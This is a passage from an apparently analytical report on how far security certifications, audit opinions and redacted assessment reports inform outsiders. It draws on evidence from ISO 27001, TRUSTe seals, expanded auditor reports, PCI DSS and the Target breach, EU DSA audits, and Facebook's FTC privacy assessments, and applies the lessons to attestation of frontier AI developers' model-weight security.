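A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most relevant areas of the standard. Because the sample includes only breaches, it can help show what went wrong but not how often certified companies avoid a breach. Mirtsch and colleagues surveyed 125 certified companies in Germany about their motives and the effects they had noticed, but had no uncertified companies for comparison.

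Other researchers have studied share prices, with conflicting results. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security*, examined 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications from 2001 to 2018 and found that the companies' shares did worse than expected. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found the reverse for 111 announcements. Investors might dislike the cost of certification, take it as a sign of past trouble, or expect it to bring in customers, but none of these reactions would show whether the company had become harder to break into.

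The strongest study is about security controls rather than certificates. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses an official survey of Israeli companies from 2020 and 2021. Companies often buy security after an attack, and those with more controls had reported more incidents, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The study instead compares companies that had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive with companies that knew of the directive but had not fully implemented it.

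The 384 companies that had implemented the directive used an average of 15.8 of the survey's 20 controls, and 42% of them had handled an incident in the past year. The other 609 averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had handled an incident. If the extra controls explain the whole gap, each extra control lowered the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points (7 divided by 1.1). After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, Gandal and colleagues estimated that large companies using cloud services could cut their risk from 81% to 58% by using 18 controls instead of 13. For the riskiest group, adopting all six basic controls, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the risk from 80% to 42%.

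The estimated effects are large, but they depend on the assumption that following the directive reduced incidents only by adding controls. Companies that follow a directive of more than 140 pages may also train their staff better or respond faster to warnings, and the estimates would wrongly include those benefits in the effect of the controls. The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents if the company had to handle them, so the figures are not breach rates.

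Certification might bring similar benefits if it leads companies to adopt controls they would otherwise have skipped. Gandal and colleagues cite one more direct study, by Toftegaard in 2022, which found that ISO/IEC 27001 certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. It is also unclear how far results from ordinary companies apply to a frontier developer facing attackers who are willing to spend years and millions of dollars to steal one set of weights.

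## How much a short opinion tells its reader

The ISO certificates, SOC 3 summaries and audit opinions that reach the public are nearly always favourable. *The art of conversation* (Minutti-Meza, 2021), a review of research on audit reports, reports that most companies on large stock markets receive a standard clean opinion. A reader who can guess the result in advance learns little from it, and information theory can measure how little.

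An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose that 95% of opinions are clean. A clean one then carries log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits, and any other kind carries log₂(1/0.05) = 4.322 bits. On average, a reader who learns the result gets

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29 bits.

A reader can learn at most 0.29 bits about the developer's security from the result alone, and less if assessors make mistakes. About three quarters of that information comes from the rare unfavourable opinion, which is the one a developer would most like to withhold.

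### What a clean letter should do to a reader's confidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean letter should change a reader's mind. Suppose a hospital believes that 80% of developers have adequate security, and that an adequate developer gets a clean letter 98% of the time. How much a clean letter should raise the hospital's confidence in a developer then depends on how often inadequate developers get one too.

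If inadequate developers pass 20% of the time, then out of 1,000 developers, 784 adequate ones and 40 inadequate ones get clean letters. A clean letter should then raise the hospital's confidence in a developer from 80% to 784/824, or 95%. If inadequate developers pass 60% of the time, 120 of them get clean letters, and confidence rises only to 784/904, or 87%.

| | Inadequate developers pass 20% of the time | They pass 60% of the time |
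|---|---|---|
| Share of all letters that are clean | 82% | 90% |
| Confidence after a clean letter | 95% | 87% |
| Confidence after an unfavourable letter | 9% | 17% |
| Uncertainty about adequacy removed, out of 0.72 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.15 bits |

The hospital can't look up how often inadequate developers pass. At best it can count the clean letters, and a high count could mean that assessors are lenient or that developers fixed their problems before the assessor signed, which is what an audit is supposed to achieve.

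### Why an assessor might profit from revealing little

An assessor who knows exactly how good each developer is could publish a score instead of a pass. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

The earlier disclosure model, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, can illustrate why. A single assessor now sets the cost of disclosure as a fee, f. If its letters state each developer's exact quality, developers with quality below 2f don't buy one. The assessor earns f × (1 − 2f) per developer in the market. This peaks at 0.125 when the fee is 0.25 and half the developers buy.

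Suppose instead that the letters contain no information about quality. As before, all developers buy one, and customers value each developer at 0.5. If customers assume the worst about any developer without a letter, the assessor can charge just under 0.5 and earn four times as much as before. The minimal standard arises because the assessor would still turn away developers so careless that customers would be better off without them. Admitting those developers would lower the value of every letter.

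The result depends on a single certifier and fixed quality. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, since a strong developer would pay a rival certifier to publish its score. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers can choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest in it. Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) found that certification in that case raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

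Frontier developers can choose how much to spend on security, so the extreme result doesn't apply to them directly. But few firms could assess them competently, and competition helps only if developers compete to prove their quality rather than look for a lenient assessor.

An assessor may also keep its letter short for the public's benefit. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that a certifier who wants to inform the public may do better by publishing only a pass than by publishing exact scores, because mediocre companies will apply for a pass but not for a published 55 out of 100. They give the example of energy labels in the United States, where the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost. By that reasoning, a law that made attestation letters mandatory could require more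 detail than a voluntary scheme could, because developers could not opt out.

### When the seal marks the worse websites

Certificates that are easy to get can be misleading. In the 2000s, many websites paid private organisations for privacy seals to display to visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used data on about half a million of the most visited sites to test whether those with seals deserved more trust.

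Edelman's measurements came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software entered a fresh email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5%). A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less. The difference shrank but persisted when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

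Economists call this adverse selection. The worst sites have the most to gain from a seal, and they will get it if nobody checks them properly. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years, and had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without finding that any of them required a site to change. The problem seems to have grown. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of those certified in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the older lists by how the sites behaved later. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed.

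TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting the finding, because a failure rate doesn't show what kind of sites applied. TRUSTe's privacy rules also didn't limit how much email a site sent or forbid spyware in its downloads, so a site could meet them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of safety made the same mistake as a customer who assumes that a SOC 2 report covers model weights.

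BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory complaints record, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. However, the sample is small, and there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer untrustworthy sites if the seal had been unrelated to trustworthiness. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and the programme eventually closed to new applicants.

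### Financial auditors move beyond pass or fail

Clean opinions can differ. UT News' *Investors May Be Missing Hidden Warnings in Audit Reports* (2015) describes a study of more than 30,000 clean US opinions from 2000 to 2009. The study found that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later if the auditor had added certain kinds of explanation, for example about mergers or the use of estimates. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators decided that auditors should tell investors more.

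The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) acted first. From September 2013, it required auditors of companies with a premium listing in London to describe the most important risks of misstatement in the accounts. They also had to report how they applied materiality and what the audit covered (FRC 2022). The IAASB followed by issuing the standard ISA 701, and the PCAOB by rewriting AS 3101.

| Rules | What the auditor describes | When they took effect |
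|---|---|---|
| UK, 2013 | Risks of material misstatement, which became key audit matters in a 2016 revision | Financial years ending from September 2013 |
| ISA 701 | Key audit matters: those "of most significance in the audit" | Years ending from 15 December 2016, where countries adopted it |
| AS 3101 | Critical audit matters, which must relate to a material account or disclosure | Years ending from 30 June 2019 for the largest companies, and from 15 December 2020 for most others |

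In all three systems, auditors choose which matters to report from the issues they discuss with the company's audit committee. The American definition is narrower because it requires both a link to a material account or disclosure and an especially difficult judgement by the auditor. UK reports typically contain three or four matters, and American ones only one or two. Minutti-Meza gives the example of Unilever, whose 2019 accounts had two matters under the American rules, and those two and three more under the international ones.

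KPMG's April 2014 report on Rathbone Brothers, a British investment manager, contains an early example. KPMG named two related legal claims and the note in the accounts that described them. It explained that the directors had set no money aside because they thought the company would probably not have to pay. KPMG treated this as a risk because the cases were complicated, the insurance might not cover them, and the sums could be material.

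An investor could learn from this where to look and which of the directors' judgements was open to question. But the description of the risk didn't include KPMG's own view of the odds, and Rathbone had already described both cases in its results announcement eight weeks earlier.

The rules encourage this sort of repetition. ISA 701 tells auditors to avoid "inappropriately being the provider of original information" about a company, and to encourage its managers to disclose the information instead. The PCAOB doesn't forbid new information, but its staff don't expect auditors to give any unless they need it to explain the matter. In 2014 a few British auditors went further and published what they found when they examined each risk. The FRC's *Extended auditor's reports* notes that investors broadly welcomed this.

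An auditor can also list the right problem as a key audit matter without alerting readers. KPMG's report on the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a large British contractor, listed contract revenue and goodwill (the premium a company pays for businesses it buys) among its three key audit matters. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed in 2018, and critics accused KPMG of failing to challenge managers' assumptions about both matters. Minutti-Meza doubts that the wording would have made investors look more closely. Contract revenue is difficult to audit at any large contractor, so the heading alone would not have set Carillion apart.

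### What investors learned

If the longer reports tell investors something new, share prices or trading should react when companies publish them. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor’s report in the United Kingdom*, looked for such a reaction in the two years before and after the 2013 reform. They compared premium companies, which had to adopt the longer report, with companies on London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which didn't yet. The typical report had grown from one page to three and described four risks, one of which the company's audit committee had not mentioned. They found no significant change in investors' reactions, and the reactions did not depend on a report's length or the number of risks it listed.

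According to Minutti-Meza, Lennox and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the risks reflected real uncertainty about the accounts. But when they searched companies' earlier announcements, annual reports and conference calls by hand, they found that investors had already been told about the vast majority of these risks.

This explanation suggests that the reports should be more useful where investors know less. *The consequences of expanded audit reports for small and risky companies* (Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the AIM companies, which had to adopt the new reports in 2017. These companies are smaller and riskier, and outsiders know less about them. The reports still had negligible value to investors. They were also shorter and contained fewer matters, so auditors may have had less to say, or chosen to say less, where readers most needed the information.

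Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2022), in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report*, reached a similar conclusion for Hong Kong and mainland China, which could be compared with each other because they adopted the rules a year apart. Minutti-Meza co-wrote three of these studies and the review, so those four papers are not independent of one another, but Lennox's group agrees with him.

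Other researchers disagree. *Is expanded auditor reporting meaningful?* links the UK reports to changes in trading volume, price volatility and the spread between buying and selling prices. Another UK study in Minutti-Meza's review found that lenders offered easier terms after the reform, especially to companies with fewer reported risks. Banks may well read audit reports more carefully than the average shareholder does, and share prices wouldn't reflect that effect.

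The American evidence is mixed. A 2023 study by Burke and colleagues found that critical audit matters generally gave the market no new information, but that share prices fell when a matter was unexpected, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. *Critical Audit Matters and SEC Filing Review* (2026) found that companies whose matters used more uncertain language were more likely to get questions from SEC staff about related issues. The matters therefore seem to identify real difficulties, even when investors already know about them.

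Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion. Klevak and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Audit Matters*, found that among the first large American companies to report, those with longer descriptions had more volatile share prices. They suspect that investors mistook detail for risk. But companies that are hard to audit may be riskier, and the study covered July 2019 to May 2020, which included the market disruption early in the pandemic. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Effects of Attribution and Auditors' Response Readability of Critical Audit Matter*, found that wording affects valuations. When the auditor's response was easy to read, people lowered their valuation of a company more if the auditor attributed the difficulty to its managers than to the nature of the accounts.

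### Whether auditors and managers behaved differently

A public description could be worthwhile even if no reader learns from it, because people may be more careful when they know one will be published. A 2019 study by Reid, Carcello and colleagues supports this. After the UK reform, companies had smaller abnormal accruals, which are gaps between profit and cash that a statistical model can't explain. Such gaps may be a sign of manipulated accounts. Fewer companies only just met analysts' forecasts, which is another possible sign. Audit fees did not rise noticeably.

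Gutierrez and colleagues found no improvement in accruals. When they tried to reconcile the two studies, the result depended on how they calculated accruals and which years they included, and they could not reproduce the result on forecasts. *Assessing the impact of the new auditor's report* (2019) did find lower abnormal accruals in New Zealand, but its samples were small and it had no comparison group, so other changes at the same time may explain the drop. Better audits for the same fee are possible, but extra work would normally cost more.

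The evidence on managers is stronger. Burke and colleagues found that American companies changed the notes in their accounts that critical audit matters referred to, presumably because managers didn't want the auditor to direct readers to a careless note. But better-written notes don't necessarily mean that a company is better run, and investors didn't react much to the changes.

Disclosure could even make auditors more lenient. In an experiment that Minutti-Meza describes, participants proposed smaller corrections to a doubtful estimate when they knew the report would list it as a key audit matter. The researchers think participants felt that the public warning gave them permission to let the number stand.

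Many readers also complain that the descriptions are boilerplate. FRC (2022) mentions concerns that reports had become too long and standardised after an early burst of innovation. Two researchers who studied more than 3,000 Australian reports from 2017 and 2018 found that 70% of companies had the same topics in both years. The repetition may be accurate, since goodwill that is hard to value one year will probably be hard to value the next, but readers learn little from it. *Standard KAMs, Canary KAMs, and Naughty KAMs* (2025) reports interviews with a small group of informed investors, who ignored matters that were repetitive or generic.

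Repetition reduces the information in an answer, and the reduction can be measured in bits. If an assessor has to name which of eight equally likely areas was the hardest to examine, the answer carries log₂(8) = 3 bits, about ten times as much as the clean-or-not result. If there is a 70% chance that the answer is the same as last year's, and the other seven areas are equally likely, it carries an average of only 1.7 bits for someone who has read last year's letter. The answer carries no information if every assessor always writes "access to model weights".

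Even so, some investors want more of this information. In January 2026 the PCAOB posted a report in which its Investor Advisory Group called for better critical audit matters and rated the British versions more highly (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*).

### Readers with fewer other sources

The finding that investors already knew about most of the risks probably doesn't apply to security. A hospital can't learn how a developer stores model weights from last year's financial statements or from managers' discussions with analysts. If an assessor wrote that emergency accounts had been the hardest part of the examination, that would probably be news to almost everyone outside the developer. Share prices fell after unexpected critical audit matters, which suggests that readers respond to news.

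But the AIM companies give reason for caution, because their auditors also had less informed readers and still told them little. The limit on disclosing original information probably contributed. Security assessors who adopted the same limit could describe only what the developer had already published, which might be a paragraph about two approvals. A letter with key security matters would need a different rule, such as allowing new information once the developer has fixed the weakness.

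The effect on managers seems likely to carry over to security audits and may be stronger. A finance director can prepare for the auditor's comment by rewriting a note in the financial statements, whereas a head of security who expects a public mention of emergency accounts has good reason to remove them. The hospital benefits from that even if it never reads the letter. The danger that assessors will mention a problem publicly instead of insisting on a repair also carries over.

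Comparisons between developers would be hard. A hospital that receives one letter listing five matters and another listing one might choose the developer with one, though that developer's assessor may only have been less thorough. In UK audits, differences between lead partners explained 10% to 19% of the variation in how matters were written, while differences between audit firms explained only 2% to 5%. With a handful of frontier developers and perhaps as few lead assessors, readers could easily mistake one assessor's habits for a difference in security.

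Researchers would also find it harder to tell whether the letters worked. Edelman could test privacy seals because SiteAdvisor had independently measured half a million sites, and accounting researchers can use the share prices and published accounts of thousands of companies. No one outside the developers has a comparable measure of how well they protect their weights. Without one, readers can't learn how often developers with inadequate security pass, so they can't tell whether a clean letter should raise the hospital's confidence to 95% or only to 87%.

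## Redacted reports in card payments, online platforms and privacy orders

Public failures at Target, an American retailer, in 2013 and at Facebook in 2018 showed that favourable assessments of the two companies had been poor guides. In both cases an assessor had written a detailed report for a few readers, and everyone else had at most a summary or a redacted copy. The European Union also requires large online platforms to publish redacted audits, but most of those are unfavourable.

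### Card payments

The big card brands created the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes PCI DSS, a security standard for companies that handle card data. A large merchant hires and pays an approved firm to assess it against the standard every year. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard's text, each of these firms signs an agreement with the Council to follow its rules for assessors, including rules on protecting confidential information.

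The assessor writes the detailed results in a Report on Compliance. The merchant and the assessor sign an Attestation of Compliance, a summary that the merchant can share. The PCI Security Standards Council (2016) intends the full report to be final before anyone signs the summary.

The payment company Adyen requires the attestation from its largest merchants, but tells them to keep the full report confidential because it describes their internal infrastructure and policies, and promises never to ask for it (*What are the accepted PCI documents?*). This means one less company holds a sensitive document, but Adyen has also chosen not to check the assessor's work, which it has good reason to do. Others may ask for more, since the PCI Security Standards Council (2023) leaves reporting requirements to the card brands.

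Even the attestation can contain details useful to a thief. The *2025 PCI Attestation of Compliance* (2025) for ATPCO, a company that distributes airline fares, is available online. It states that ATPCO keeps card data in a DB2 database on a mainframe and names the software that manages the encryption keys. Companies can redact an attestation before sharing it, but the PCI Security Standards Council advises them to consult the card brand or the merchant's bank first, because requirements vary. The Council also suggests confidentiality agreements for sharing sensitive information that a customer needs.

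Shoppers normally see neither document.

In November and December 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service report *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the company's reported costs at $248 million. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators that the company had been certified as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013. The trade magazine Digital Transactions noted that he gave no details of the assessment, and that several other companies had reported breaches less than a year after passing theirs.

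Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to look for weaknesses in its networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site that obtained the confidential results, reported that nothing would have stopped an intruder inside the network from reaching every cash register in every store. Target commissioned the study because it expected lawsuits from banks that had paid to replace their customers' cards. Those banks would have had good reason to read the September report critically, but the card scheme did not send it to them.

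The card industry's usual reply in such cases is that the breached company was not compliant at the time, whatever its attestation said. That can be true, because a control that worked in September may have stopped working by November. But investigators who search a breached company for violations will nearly always find one. Suppose a standard has 250 requirements, and on any given day a careful company has a 99% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so about 92% of careful companies would be non-compliant whether or not thieves had broken in. To show that non-compliance explains a breach, investigators need to find a missing control that would have stopped the thieves.

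Even with the reply, an outsider would need the full report to tell whether the company let its controls lapse after the assessment or the assessor missed an existing problem. The reply also implies that an attestation can be a bad guide to a company's security only two months later.

A company could also meet the standard and still be easy to rob. Troy Leach, the Council's chief technology officer, said in an article copied to the BreachExchange mailing list that PCI DSS required merchants to encrypt card data only in storage or when sending it over a public network, not at the point of sale or within their own networks. A thief who had reached the cash registers could therefore find readable card numbers that the standard allowed to be there. Leach would not comment on whether this had happened at Target.

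### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for a yearly independent audit by an auditor it chooses. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must then explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

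Under Article 42, the platform sends the full report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes a public version. It may leave out of the public version confidential information and details that would create significant security weaknesses, threaten public security or harm users, but it must give the regulators its reasons. The regulators can compare the two versions and object if the platform removed something only because it was embarrassing.

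A vague audit report can leave readers as uninformed as a redacted one. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that researchers had trouble identifying the auditors' methods and evidence. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that some reports included a table of methods, while others didn't consistently specify how the auditor had tested each obligation. If an auditor doesn't describe its tests, the platform has nothing to redact, and the Commission learns little more from the full report than the public does from the published version.

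KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, compared the first two rounds:

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

Most platforms received a negative overall opinion despite passing on most obligations, because one failure is enough. The overall opinion is therefore of little use to a reader, and the results for each obligation are more informative. In 2025, for example, 43% of the reports were negative about whether the platform promptly told people its decision on content they had reported and how to challenge it. Auditors can publish a failure like this more freely than a security assessor can publish a security flaw, because knowing about it doesn't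 help anyone break into the platform.

Temu and XNXX had not published their audits when the other services did in late 2025, according to Compact (2026), a KPMG magazine. The third round of audits covers 2025–2026 and adds a code of conduct on disinformation (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

The drop in negative judgements from 11% to 6% may exaggerate the improvement. KPMG's percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a failure disappears from the count if the next auditor declines to judge it. This appears to have happened at X, formerly Twitter.

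The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to things like public health and civic debate. Most auditors in the first round checked mainly whether a platform had the right procedures and paperwork. At least three, for example, recommended clearer rules on when to assess a new feature, without saying whether the platform should have assessed any particular one.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on these duties. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but never provided it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard and had not considered whether it also created risks.

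X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission, which was already investigating the same duties, might interpret them differently. X then hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to an association of accounting firms that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give an opinion on an obligation the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed that advice.

The association's stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. But an auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it did see and explain the limitation. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. He notes that another researcher, Daniel Holznagel, doubts the law permits these refusals. He adds that the Commission had not settled the matter by December 2025.

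Albert thinks X chose an auditor that it could expect to stay silent. The sequence of events is consistent with this, and only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits. But a company may also change auditors over price or the quality of the audits, and X's reasons are not public.

The auditors' silence also makes the overall opinions hard to compare. According to KPMG, X received no negative judgements on individual obligations in 2025 but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. For the same reason, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

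The Commission can act without an auditor's opinion. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, leading to 15 investigations. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, based on its own findings. The public, however, can't demand documents from X, and FTI's findings from 2024 may be the most detailed outside judgement it gets for years.

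### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's 2012 order required it to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as the assessor. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but later ones only if the FTC asked.

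PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. The public version had 54 pages, more than half of them completely blacked out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). EPIC (2018), a privacy group, obtained a copy through a freedom-of-information request it made in March 2018.

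By then, users had learned about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Nearly 300,000 people had chosen to use a psychology professor's quiz app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends. The professor broke Facebook's rules by giving the firm data about as many as 87 million people. He collected the data before PwC wrote its assessment, and CBS News reported that Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, ten months into the period PwC was assessing. They did not tell the affected users at the time. The public version of the assessment doesn't show whether they told PwC.

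### What PwC tested

PwC tested a privacy programme that Facebook had defined. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, argues that this approach lets a company choose its own test. She borrows a security expert's comparison to a high jumper who designs the bar. The assessor confirms that he cleared it, but the audience doesn't know how high it was.

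PwC's assessments of Google, which was under a similar order, had only seven points, including that Google had a written privacy programme and that employees were working on it. Gray complains that neither company's assessments seemed to map where users' data went, which would make it hard to notice if any had gone astray. The public version of the Google assessment also didn't mention a privacy violation that the FTC was pursuing over the same period.

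Gray goes too far when she describes such assessments as relying on "conclusory hearsay". PwC did test Facebook's controls, and its assessment listed the tests and results. But a test might be only an interview or a check that a policy existed, and the redactions often prevented readers from finding out. Gray had worked at the FTC and later worked for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, so she has relevant experience but also a possible interest in the outcome.

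Two years earlier, the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle had argued that policymakers wrongly assumed these assessments were as rigorous as formal audits, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*. The confusion benefited both the company and the FTC, since each could present the assessments as effective oversight. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that an audit uses criteria fixed in advance, while an assessment uses criteria set by the company. Many accountants would not accept that definition, but it identifies the weakness in PwC's work for Facebook better than the choice between the labels "audit" and "assessment" does.

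FTC staff read the assessments and asked questions. In June 2015 they asked for PwC to verify in detail how it had covered each company Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. PwC explained that acquired companies that still operated independently were outside its scope, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Much of the rest of the answer is blacked out in the public copy.

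Staff asked about acquisitions again in June 2017. This time PwC answered in one paragraph, confirming that Facebook's description of its process was consistent with the assessment and that PwC had tested the controls. In these letters, staff did not ask about app developers passing users' data to others.

### The 2019 settlement

In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the earlier order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter one. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new terms into effect:

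| Subject | Earlier assessments | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Facebook hired PwC | Facebook selects an assessor, but independent directors and an FTC official must approve the choice |
| Removal | No known role for independent directors | A majority of the directors' privacy committee must agree |
| Criteria | Facebook's nine assertions | A detailed list of duties in the order |
| Evidence | Often hidden or vaguely described | Findings may not rely primarily on management's assertions; the assessor must identify its evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
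| Acquired companies | Independently run ones largely excluded | WhatsApp included by name |
| Delivery to the FTC | After the first, only on request | Within ten days of completion, with supporting documents available on request |

The new order also covers events like the Cambridge Analytica misuse. Once Facebook confirms that an outside developer has probably obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in violation of its rules, it has 30 days to report this to the assessor and the FTC. It must then send updates every 30 days until it has investigated and fixed the problem. If this rule had applied in December 2015, PwC would have known about the misuse more than a year before it signed its assessment, unless Facebook had delayed confirming it or broken the rule.

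The assessor also meets the directors' privacy committee every quarter, partly without management present. The assessor can't withhold documents from the FTC by claiming that they are confidential or contain trade secrets. Facebook still selects and pays the assessor, whereas Gray had suggested that the FTC could hire assessors and make the companies pay.

The order did much less for the public, since it doesn't require Facebook to publish the assessments. When the first one was finished, Facebook's chief privacy officer for products announced in a blog post, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), that the company had sent it to the FTC, the Justice Department and the directors' committee. Gray had questioned why the FTC redacts assessments so heavily when it publishes companies' own compliance reports in full. She thought publishing the assessments might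 make assessors more careful about relying on management.

The FTC seems to have used the stronger assessments. In May 2023 it proposed tightening the order again and said the assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC (2025) case docket includes a response from Meta, Facebook's parent company, opposing the change, and Commission orders from as late as March 2024.

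### When a second reader can catch a weak assessment

A regulator can catch only some mistakes by reading an assessor's file. FTC staff could see that PwC's treatment of acquired companies was unclear, so they asked about it. But if Facebook had not told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, the file would not have shown the omission, and staff would have needed another source to discover it, such as a whistleblower or the incident reports that the FTC later required.

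The European Commission has the full reports and can demand documents from a platform. Users can also discover many failures themselves. For example, if an auditor passes a platform whose complaint form doesn't work, anyone who tries to complain can show that the auditor was wrong.

No second reader of this kind saw Target's report before the breach. The banks that later bore some of the cost did not have it, and nobody outside the company could see whether an intruder could reach the cash registers. In 2016 the FTC announced a study of the firms that perform card-security assessments, but Gray writes that she doesn't know what came of it.

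The second reader also has to be willing to criticise the assessor. In 2012 the FTC told a human rights group that the assessments would be an effective way to monitor Facebook. Staff who later found them inadequate would have had to admit that the agency had promised too much. Adyen doesn't read its merchants' reports, so it avoids this problem but has to trust the assessor's signature.

Outsiders can't test how well a developer protects its model weights, so that protection is more like Target's network than a complaint form. A regulator or insurer with a frontier developer's full report could spot a narrow scope or a small sample. But it probably wouldn't discover an incident that the developer had hidden from the assessor, unless an employee spoke up or the stolen weights appeared somewhere.

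## Shopping for a favourable assessor

A regulator or insurer can question a weak report only if it receives it. A developer that gets an unfavourable report could keep it private, hire another assessor and send out only the second one. Accountants call this opinion shopping. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) cites the SEC's 1988 definition of the practice as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that suits the company but may make its accounts less reliable.

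Dismissing an assessor is only the best-known way to do it. The examples here are invented.

| Route | Example | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the assessor | The assessor plans to qualify its opinion because of the emergency accounts, so the developer replaces it | A clean letter with a new signature |
| Sounding out several firms | The developer asks four firms how they would treat such accounts and hires the most relaxed | One assessor |
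| Narrowing the scope | The developer leaves out the research cluster | A clean letter about "production systems" |
| Choosing easier criteria | The developer requires a second approval only for released models | A letter saying that it met the criteria |
| Stopping early | The developer cancels the contract after a bad first month | Nothing |

Confidentiality makes all of these harder to notice. A dismissed assessor usually can't explain what happened because it promised to keep the developer's secrets, and the other firms the developer sounded out have probably signed similar promises. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers nearly always negotiate assessments one at a time under confidential contracts, and that some don't disclose who the assessor is. If outsiders don't know who the assessor is, they can't notice when the developer replaces it.

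Changes to scope and criteria are easier to spot, because a proper letter identifies both. But a reader has to compare the letter with last year's, and the full report, which would show why the developer made the change, is secret.

### What four tries do to a clean letter

Shopping can work even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor would mistakenly pass an inadequate developer 20% of the time. If the developer can try four assessors, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is

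1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, or 59%.

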